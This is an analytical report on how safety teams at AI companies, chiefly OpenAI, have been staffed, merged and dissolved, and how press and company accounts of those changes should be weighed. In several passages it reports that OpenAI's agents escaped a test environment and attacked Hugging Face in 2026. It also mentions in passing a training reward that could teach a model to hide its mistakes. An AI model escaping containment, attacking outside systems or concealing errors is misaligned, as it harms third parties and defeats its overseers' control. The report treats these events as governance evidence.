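# Staffing and role changes in safety work at AI companies

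## What safety staff at AI companies do and how their roles change

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people whose main task is to find, reduce or report the risks those systems create. Some study how to make a model follow its developers' intentions. Others test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some ban abusive customers, and others advise the chief executive on whether to release a model. In this report, "safety function" means any such group or post, including ethics staff, whatever its official name.

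Safety staff resign, lose their jobs or move to other work, and outsiders often judge how much a company cares about safety by these changes. Many of the best-known cases are at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It has taken apart three safety structures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), although OpenAI disputes the latest case. Dissolving a team removes a veto over releases only if the team had one, so it helps to know what each function can stop.

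### The functions and their powers

Alignment researchers try to make models reliably do what people intend. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company shut down in May 2024, worked on this problem for future systems more capable than humans. Alignment researchers produce training methods and findings, but they usually have no authority to stop a model's development or release. Their influence depends on whether the people training the next model use their results.

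Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model can contribute to mass harm. OpenAI calls this work Preparedness. Its first written procedure was 27 pages long and used a matrix of risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the work. OpenAI later advertised for a new head, whose duties included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Testers cannot block a launch, but their results can oblige the company to put safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

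Product-safeguard staff work on models already in use. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that define usage policies, monitor behaviour, take enforcement action and pass what they learn to researchers. They can cut off a customer immediately, which is faster than an alignment researcher can stop anything, but the scope of that power is much smaller. Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on, and they can refuse access to both. Increasingly, they also have to contain the models themselves. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company cut its training clusters off from the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

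Ethics and responsible-AI staff look at harms such as discrimination, usually as advisers to product teams. Policy staff deal with governments and help draft the company's public commitments. Neither group can normally veto a release, though outsiders may later hold the company to a commitment that a policy researcher helped write. Executives make release decisions, and two kinds of committee oversee them: internal review committees of employees and committees of the board of directors.

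### OpenAI's chain from test to release

OpenAI has both kinds of committee, and its April 2025 framework describes how they relate. In May 2026 OpenAI still called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, so some of its details may change.

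Before release, every OpenAI model in scope goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or concludes that it needs evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as laboratory studies. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, the planned protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence about the protections, or proposes stricter conditions.

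The SAG only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Company leaders also appoint the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leaders can also make decisions without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Independence, for a safety function, means being able to object to or block a decision without permission from the people who want it, and the SAG can only object.

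The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now the OpenAI Foundation, can block a release. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse those decisions. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, these powers include delaying a model until the company resolves safety concerns. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the SSC, has described the same power. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release, citing confidentiality, so outsiders do not know whether this power has ever changed a launch.

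Safety staff also report to ordinary managers, and this reporting line determines who can overrule a team in its daily work. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A company can change its reporting lines without changing its release procedure, but the two are still connected because the SAG works largely from reports that the teams write.

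By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before its release to outside customers. OpenAI wrote that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, which leaves open how many reach either body.

### Kinds of change

Staffing news covers resignations, dismissals, reassignments, unfilled posts, team dissolutions and mergers, new reporting lines and new appointments. These changes differ in their effects on a safety function's skills, authority, independence and visibility to outsiders.

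When a safety employee resigns, the company loses that person's skill and memory. The post keeps its formal powers if the company fills it. Outsiders may learn more about the company's safety work for a while, because people who leave can talk about it, within the limits of any exit agreement (a contract signed on leaving that may restrict what they disclose). A dismissal removes the same skill and can also change what the remaining staff are willing to put in writing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 warned of this effect. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI blamed their handling of sensitive information and denied that raising concerns had played any part.

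When a company reassigns safety staff, it keeps their skills but the safety team loses them, and outsiders can easily miss the change. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor at Preparedness, moved to work on health care, and the newsletter Obsolete learned of this from his LinkedIn page weeks later. An unfilled post is even harder to interpret, because outsiders may not know whether nobody exercises its authority or other people do so without the title. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the SAG had taken over governance. Eight months later the company was advertising for a head of preparedness.

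When a company dissolves a safety team, its members may leave or carry on the same work elsewhere in the company. The company can keep all the same skills and tests, but it loses the one team that assembled an overall view of the risks and that regulators and reporters could hold responsible. This difference is central to a dispute from July 2026. The Next Web described separate owners for biological and cyber risk and no apparent job losses. OpenAI accepted roughly that description but denied that it had disbanded the team.

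A merger puts two teams under one head, and its effect depends a good deal on which team the head comes from. A merger that places safety staff inside the teams that build models or products is called integration. Safety staff then hear of problems sooner and can change a design while that is still easy. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July 2026 merger on these grounds, promising safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. But integration makes safety staff less independent, since the manager who wants the launch may also assess the person objecting to it. A new reporting line can have the same effect even if everyone keeps the same desk, tests and job title. Mergers and new reporting lines are both reorganisations, meaning changes in which team does the work or to whom it reports, whether or not anyone leaves.

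A new appointment adds skill, but it adds authority only if the post carries some. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the SSC in September 2026, and that committee does have authority. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Visibility can also improve without a change of staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes outside evaluators gaining access to OpenAI's unreleased models and training data.

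### Four meanings of "priority"

The claim that a company has downgraded safety can refer to money and computing power, authority over releases, the quality of the staff, or the company's actual practices. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Computing power is the scarce resource in AI research, so it often matters more than salaries. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained on leaving that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In August 2026 Constantin put OpenAI's new monitoring of its models at "about 20% of compute overhead". The first figure is computing power promised for research, while the second is computing power used to run a safeguard. A company could cut the first while raising the second, and people would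 disagree in good faith about whether safety had improved.

Safety staff can lose their authority when one person leaves or changes roles. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". The source is anonymous and the judgement is a colleague's, but if it is right, his reassignment in July 2024 mattered more than several resignations by people without such power. Staff quality is the hardest of the four to observe. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who left OpenAI in early 2024, but a list of well-known departures is little evidence of the ability of those who stayed or joined later.

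A company's conduct means the tests it runs, the results it publishes and the releases it delays. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal training and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This followed the summer's reorganisation, but it also followed a public disaster, so it may not show how the company would have behaved unprompted.

### How far one event should move a reader

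An event is evidence that a company is downgrading safety if it is more probable at a company that is doing so than at one that is not. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the event is not evidence either way, however dramatic it looks.

Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a company downgrading safety has a 0.5 probability of dissolving a safety team in a given period and that a company not doing so has a 0.3 probability. Companies reorganise for many reasons, so the second figure should not be tiny. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. A reader who began undecided, at 0.5, should move to

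(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.625.

That is a modest shift for what would probably be a large headline. A reader who started at 0.2 would reach only 0.29.

More specific information does better. The table splits the same invented event into three versions whose probabilities add up to the original 0.5 and 0.3.

| What outsiders learn (all figures invented) | Probability if downgrading | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
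|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team ends | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.625 |
| It ends just after opposing a release, and nobody takes over its tests | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| It ends, and the company does not disclose who has the work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| It ends, and named people carry on its tests | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With these figures, the last version of the news should make a reader slightly less worried than before. The version with the opposed release is rarer than a plain dissolution in both kinds of company, but it is much stronger evidence, because only the ratio of its probabilities in the two kinds matters.

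Three independent events with a likelihood ratio of 1.67 each would multiply to about 4.6 and raise an undecided reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.82. But if one reorganisation prompts two resignations, the three reports describe something closer to a single event, and multiplying their ratios counts it three times. The probabilities also depend on what the reader means by "downgrading", since a loss of authority and a cut in computing power may make different events likely. Estimating how likely the events are at companies that are not downgrading safety requires a base rate, which is how often such changes happen in general.

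### Main events, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Company | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Timnit Gebru joins and co-leads the Ethical AI team | Widely reported |
| December 2020 | Google | Gebru leaves; she calls it a dismissal, Google a resignation | Widely reported |
| February 2021 | Google | Google dismisses Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead | Widely reported |
| 2021 | OpenAI | Former OpenAI safety staff start Anthropic | Obsolete |
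| 2021 | OpenAI | Paul Christiano leaves | Raj |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | News emerges that lay-offs have ended the ethics and society team | Widely reported |
| November 2023 | Meta | Meta disperses its Responsible AI team | Widely reported |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework | Axios |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks | Transformer |
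| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign; OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Transformer |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | The board forms the Safety and Security Committee | Quartz |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Aleksander Mądry moves from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning | Obsolete |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | John Schulman, alignment lead, leaves for Anthropic | Obsolete |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | The SSC becomes an independent board committee under Zico Kolter | Quartz |
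| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage resigns; OpenAI dissolves the AGI Readiness team | Obsolete |
| November 2024 | OpenAI | Lilian Weng, safety lead, leaves | Obsolete |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move from Preparedness becomes public | Obsolete |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI advertises for a head of preparedness | SiliconANGLE |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI hires Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness | The Next Web |
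| July 2026 | OpenAI | News emerges that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, is leaving; safety teams move under Mia Glaese | Engadget |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | The Next Web |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon, researcher, resigns | Raj |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paul Christiano joins the SSC | Raj |
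| October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI confirms that it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni | Financial Express |

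## Company accounts of reorganised safety teams

When a company reorganises its safety staff, it usually gives some account of the change, such as a blog post, a spokesperson's statement or a memo that reaches the press. These accounts are fairly reliable about who now reports to whom, because employees would notice a false organisation chart. They are much weaker evidence of why the change happened. A company that wanted fewer objections from its safety staff and one that wanted better safety work could both announce that they were bringing safety closer to research, so the announcement barely helps outsiders tell which motive was behind the change. Outsiders can learn more by checking later who moved, who took over each task, and who can still delay a release.

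### Superalignment and the board committee

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to ensure the safety of superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

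Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI folded the safety team's remaining members into its broader research efforts. The company told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. In that statement, it did not say whether the team's four-year deadline still stood, or how many of the researchers would continue studying future systems instead of improving current ones. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research. He left for Anthropic three months later, so the work needed a new leader again.

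Less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee. Morris described this as Altman leading "a new team with the same charge", but the two bodies had different jobs. Superalignment was a research group with no authority over releases. The committee's job was to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across all of OpenAI's projects. It may have improved oversight, but it did no research and so did not replace the team.

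The committee was also not very independent at first. Altman sat on it with three other directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI also announced five senior employees as members, including Schulman, Aleksander Mądry of Preparedness and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. By the end of November 2024, none of these three employees still held the same job. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it became independent.

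OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards. The full board would then review the committee's recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". Outsiders would not learn which recommendations the board had rejected, and the company could withhold details of those it adopted. OpenAI said in the same post that it was already training its next frontier model, so the review took place during work that the safeguards were supposed to govern.

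### AGI Readiness

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced that he was leaving and that his team would disband. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage used "readiness" to mean being able to develop, deploy and govern such systems safely, securely and beneficially. He advised OpenAI's executives and board on the subject.

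In his farewell message to staff, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced in full, Brundage gave more detail about where the work was going than OpenAI had given for Superalignment. The Economic Research team, until recently part of AGI Readiness, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other staff would go to various teams. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team Achiam was building.

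Brundage explained his resignation at length, mainly as a wish for more freedom to publish, but gave no reason for ending the team. OpenAI may have built the team around one adviser and seen no point in keeping it without him, or executives may not have wanted the advice. His message fits either explanation. OpenAI could have appointed a successor but did not. This is some evidence that it placed a low value on having a separate group for this work, but little evidence of how much it valued the individual projects.

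The economists may have benefited, since they gained a manager with a senior title and a clear subject. Brundage's task of telling the executives and the board where the company was unprepared had no named successor. Not all of his colleagues stayed in their new teams. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked closely with him, left within weeks and named the team's dissolution as one of her reasons.

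### Mission Alignment

Altman announced Achiam's new role on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. In a note that Telangana Today quoted, Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" and report directly to him.

Press accounts differ on the purpose of OpenAI's mission alignment team. Business Today (2026) wrote that OpenAI had formed it to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which first reported the team's end, described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Achiam's biography on OpenAI's page for a public event similarly described him as "defining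 and evangelizing the mission" (OpenAI, 2026).

Altman's note and the biography both suggest that the team worked on culture and communication. It was probably more like AGI Readiness, whose projects it took over, than Superalignment. If so, closing the team ended few technical experiments and probably no model tests. OpenAI still lost a small group that could work across departments and whose leader reported to the chief executive.

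Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in recent weeks and transferred its seven employees. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said six or seven employees were affected and would do similar work in their new roles. The company said the change was routine restructuring at a fast-growing business.

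The promise of similar work is hard to assess, partly because Çıtak's report doesn't name the receiving teams. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's purpose, because someone who moves from a company-wide culture team into, say, a product group can keep the same interests and many of the same tasks but probably loses the mandate to raise problems in other departments.

Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. In the company newsletter article *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described himself as "most recently" the head of Mission Alignment and did not mention that the team had ended. He would study how the world would change in response to AI with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US National Laboratories and for the Department of Energy. They planned to look at unexpected interactions between AI and world events, and at the effects of letting models use more computing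 power on each answer. Achiam had already written a paper with colleagues on AI and international security.

Achiam's research as chief futurist may be valuable, but it was not a continuation of his job as head of Mission Alignment. In that job he had worked on whether OpenAI itself was in a position to fulfil its mission, while as chief futurist he studied what AI would do to everyone else.

He held the new post for about five months. According to Gizmodo, he resigned four days before it published its story on the July 2026 merger. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that an unnamed safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July, and this was probably him.

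Mission Alignment had inherited some of AGI Readiness's projects, so those projects lost their team twice in about sixteen months. OpenAI's statements that it had moved work to other teams may well have been accurate when it made them. An outsider would have to look at the receiving team a year later to find out whether the work had continued.

### The July 2026 merger

Johannes Heidecke's exit affected a much larger part of OpenAI's safety work. He joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Weng left. The Next Web listed his responsibilities as model alignment, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and rule-based reward systems, which score a model's answers against written rules during training.

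Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke had told colleagues he was leaving after a reorganisation that combined safety and research. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's reasons comes from a staff memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer, which Wired had seen. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relays its main points. Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, took over the safety teams. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, would report to her as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

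Chen explained the reorganisation to his staff by writing that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen greatly. He concluded that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". His public statement instead emphasised that safety staff would have an earlier role.

The two explanations are compatible, but the memo is the better evidence because Chen acknowledged in it that faster releases were making safety work harder. A company trying only to reassure the public would have little reason to volunteer that. The passage still does not show what the merger was for. Chen may have wanted to remove delays between separate departments so that safety staff had enough time for their work, or he may equally have wanted safety work to fit a release schedule he did not intend to slow. Both aims would produce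 the same organisation chart, and they would lead to different decisions only when a serious test result arrived a few days before a launch.

Neither Chen's statement nor the parts of the memo that PYMNTS relays explain whether Jain could take an objection past Glaese, or who would decide if Glaese's research goals and her safety duties conflicted. Chen thanked Heidecke but did not say why he left, so it is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger or his departure gave the company an opportunity to carry it out.

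AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argued that the new structure mattered more than another departure. It noted that Glaese reports to Chen, which places the executive responsible for research above the whole safety organisation. Chen reported directly to Altman under the arrangements Altman announced in 2024. If he still does, an objection from Jain must pass through two executives with research duties before it reaches Altman, who makes release decisions, unless it goes through the Safety Advisory Group.

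The title of the newsletter's article describes the new boss as not reporting "to Safety" but omits that Glaese had been head of alignment, which is itself a safety function. OpenAI therefore put its safety staff under someone with experience in safety as well as in making models more capable. Her new post may have given alignment researchers a stronger voice in research. It also made one person responsible for goals that can conflict, even if that person is an expert in alignment.

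The merger may have changed less than the headlines implied. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an unconfirmed account that credits The Information, says safety was already reporting to Chen months earlier. If that is right, safety was already under research, and the July change put Glaese between Chen and the safety teams. Outsiders cannot tell how much independence Heidecke's department lost in July without knowing who he reported to in June.

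Chen could not have been responding to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, according to its later incident report, ten days after Wired described the merger. But the attack strained the new structure almost immediately. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" as the company learned of the models' escapes.

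Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left OpenAI in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left that summer after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly presented the summer's executive departures as a change in corporate focus before an expected stock market listing. An anonymous source told Axios they were a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Brockman's published remarks concerned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and the way OpenAI sells its technology. They do not explain why the heads of ethics and safety systems left in the same period, and it would be a mistake to assume the same commercial reason without evidence.

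### Similar accounts at Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of the members to its generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its core products and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Like OpenAI in its statements about Superalignment and Mission Alignment, Meta gave a benefit of moving the staff but did not say who would bring their findings together afterwards.

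Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in April 2024 that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be closer to where it builds its models. He moved other responsibility staff into a central trust and safety department, outside the model builders' chain of command, and promised more investment in testing there. Outsiders could later check whether that department grew.

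Within three years, Meta, Google and OpenAI all gave being closer to model builders as a reason for rather different changes, so the explanation is little help in telling their intentions apart. It may be sincere in every case. Companies were spending heavily on a small number of large models during this period, and it made sense to put many kinds of specialist near them.

In October 2024, Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its policy on dangerous capabilities. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Under that version of the policy, Kaplan and the chief executive both had to approve the release of a model that might need stronger safeguards. This arrangement gave the post real authority and kept safety close to research, but it relied on Kaplan being willing to hold back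 work in which he had a large stake.

### The case for integration

The main argument for integration, which Tom's Guide set out in its article on Bakalar's exit, is that a company makes many of the decisions that determine a model's behaviour long before it tests the finished product. Researchers choose the training data, the behaviour to reward and the tools the model can use. A separate team that first sees the model near its launch can recommend a filter, a delay or a cancellation, but may be too late to change the design.

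Early objections are also easier to accept. If a safety researcher points out during planning that a reward encourages a model to hide its mistakes, the team can change the reward in an afternoon. After months of training, acting on the same warning means starting again, so executives are more likely to overrule it. An embedded researcher with no formal power may therefore change more decisions than an independent one who can object only at the end.

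Shorter release cycles strengthen this argument. If a full set of safety tests took four weeks (an invented figure), it would occupy about 15% of a six-month cycle but two-thirds of a six-week cycle. On the shorter cycle, a department that waits for a finished model will either delay almost every release or cut its tests. Chen's memo describes this kind of pressure, and running tests during training is a reasonable response.

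Separation has not guaranteed safety teams influence. Superalignment had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of resources, but by Leike's account it still ran short of computing power. A separate team can end up with less information and equipment than the research groups around it. Supporters of integration can reasonably argue that such a team would lose little independence if it were merged into those groups.

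### The case for independence

Critics of the July merger, as The Next Web summarised them, argue that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. When a research executive has promised a model by a certain date, customers, colleagues and perhaps investors are waiting for it. The same executive sets the safety team's budget and decides which test results are serious enough to pass upwards. Even a conscientious person in that position will find some reasons for going ahead more persuasive than they should be.

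Managers can also stop objections from reaching the chief executive without anyone outside noticing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two managers stand between a safety lead and the chief executive, and that each passes on 80% of the objections that would delay a launch. Only 64% reach the chief executive. The other 36% end in conversations that leave little trace, and the company can truthfully report that it addressed every objection raised with its leadership. A direct line to the chief executive, like the one Achiam had in 2024, prevents managers from filtering out objections, although the chief executive can still reject them.

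A safety team's independence matters most when everyone knows about a problem but disagrees about whether to delay the launch. Someone then has to be able to insist on a delay even if the executive who wants to launch has heard the argument and is unconvinced. Having been involved from the start does not help the team much in that situation.

A company can also get most of the benefits of integration without merging the reporting lines. Safety researchers can sit with the model builders, attend their meetings and see their results while a manager outside research sets the safety researchers' pay and hears their objections. This is probably the best reply to Chen's public statement, because safety researchers can have an earlier role in decisions if they have access to the people making them, without reporting to those people. The drawback is that model builders may share less with colleagues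 who answer to another department. Studies of risk staff in banks and spaceflight offer some evidence on how serious this drawback is.

The choice depends largely on which failures are more common. A company gains more from putting safety staff close to the work if most dangerous problems go unnoticed until too late, and more from giving them a separate line of authority if managers usually overrule someone who noticed. The Hugging Face attack looks like a failure to notice, since OpenAI discovered its agents' role about a week after the attack ended. But outsiders do not know whether anyone had warned beforehand that the test environment was insecure. If someone had, the attack would support a separate line of authority.

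OpenAI can point to its Safety and Security Committee as an independent check on the merged organisation. It strengthened that check in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the board and the committee, bringing back expertise the company had lost when he left in 2021. Christiano had worked on alignment at OpenAI and helped develop the now standard method of training models on human judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

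Christiano's appointment provides some independence. The committee's members do not report to Chen or Glaese, and he has the technical background to recognise when a reassuring test result is weak. But the committee meets only from time to time and depends on information from OpenAI staff who now report to the executives whose decisions it reviews. Christiano will be better able to make up for the merger if he can question Jain and her staff directly and they can raise concerns with him without their managers' approval.

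## Press reports of safety staffing changes and how they go wrong

AI companies usually announce new safety teams and senior hires. They are much less likely to announce that someone has left a safety post or that a team has closed, so outsiders tend to learn of these changes from reporters. Reporters covering OpenAI have mostly been right that something had changed, but less reliable on people's titles, what happened to the work, and whether "removed" or "disbanded" was the right word.

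OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, has lost three leaders since 2023. Each time, the news came from the press or from the person who had moved, not from a company announcement.

### How the news gets out

Some reports begin with a leaked internal message. The Information, a subscription news site, first reported Aleksander Mądry's move in July 2024 with help from a person who had seen OpenAI's announcement to staff. Platformer wrote only that it "has learned" of the end of Mission Alignment, so readers could not tell whether its source was a document, a manager or one of the seven people transferred. Someone who has read a memo is a good source for its contents, but usually has a reason for sharing it and can leave things out.

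Departing employees also reveal changes to their teams. Miles Brundage made the end of the AGI Readiness team public in his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced. Others just change their online profiles. A profile is good evidence of a new title and roughly when it began, but it rarely includes the reason for the change.

Companies often comment only when a reporter asks. A spokesperson can confirm a rumour, but also chooses which part of the question to answer. Sometimes the reply includes information the company hasn't published. When Obsolete asked about Preparedness in April 2025, OpenAI said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading its Safety Advisory Group for two months. The updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the same day, described the group's role but didn't name its members.

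### Three heads of Preparedness

Press accounts disagree about when the Preparedness team began. Roth (2023), in *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*, reported its creation on 26 October 2023. Obsolete dated it to December, the month of the first Preparedness Framework. Also in December, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its former head of trust and safety, and replaced his division with teams called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which techyes copied from The Verge, has the timing wrong in its headline, since Superalignment dated from July and Preparedness from October. These mistakes are small, but they would distort any calculation of how long a team lasted.

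Mądry set up Preparedness and left it after about nine months. OpenAI told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on reasoning. The Information's source thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

Within days, reporters had described the same move in three ways. The Information's headline said that OpenAI "removes" Mądry, and CNBC also wrote "removed" after confirming the news with its own sources. Reuters' first version, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, used a more neutral verb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted that Mądry was working on an important new research project, and Reuters rewrote its story as *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. The new version was better sourced, because Reuters could cite Altman instead of another outlet's anonymous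 source, but its headline was also closer to how Altman wanted people to see the move.

Mądry stopped running Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI and moved to research on reasoning. All three descriptions fit these known facts, but "removed" also implies that he did not choose to leave the role, which none of these stories establishes. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

The reports also named different successors. Reuters relayed in its first version that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of the team's work. Its second version quoted Altman as saying that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". Obsolete later described Candela as the head and Patwardhan as running the team day to day, which reconciles most of the difference.

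CNBC pointed out that the move came less than a week before Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety. The move could have been a response to the letter only if OpenAI knew the letter was coming.

Candela stayed in the role for about eight months. When he announced his move to health care on LinkedIn in April 2025, he had already been an "intern" in that area for three weeks. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had helped prepare the new framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". Although the company also said that several teams shared the preparedness work, Obsolete treated the change as a shake-up of the team and did not report that the team had ended.

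The post then stayed empty for about ten months. OpenAI filled it on 3 February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AGI safety at Anthropic, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026). A day later, Provenance Brief's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* (2026), an aggregator's summary, made the job sound much bigger in its headline. Scandinaro's post covered only Preparedness, and Johannes Heidecke was then head of safety systems. The aggregator also mislabeled the news as academic research and advised readers to check the sample size.

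Scandinaro held the post for almost six months. Preparedness had a head for about 23 of the 33 months from October 2023 to the end of July 2026, and no head stayed longer than nine months. Given that record, another change of head in 2026 was not surprising and is weak evidence of a new attitude to safety.

### The August 2026 dispute

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which retold the report at length, said that existing teams were taking over areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. It also said that Scandinaro would stay at OpenAI and study recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve their own abilities.

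CTech also cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". If he meant Preparedness, the change went beyond one person's job. But he may have meant the July merger of safety and research, which OpenAI had justified in similar terms.

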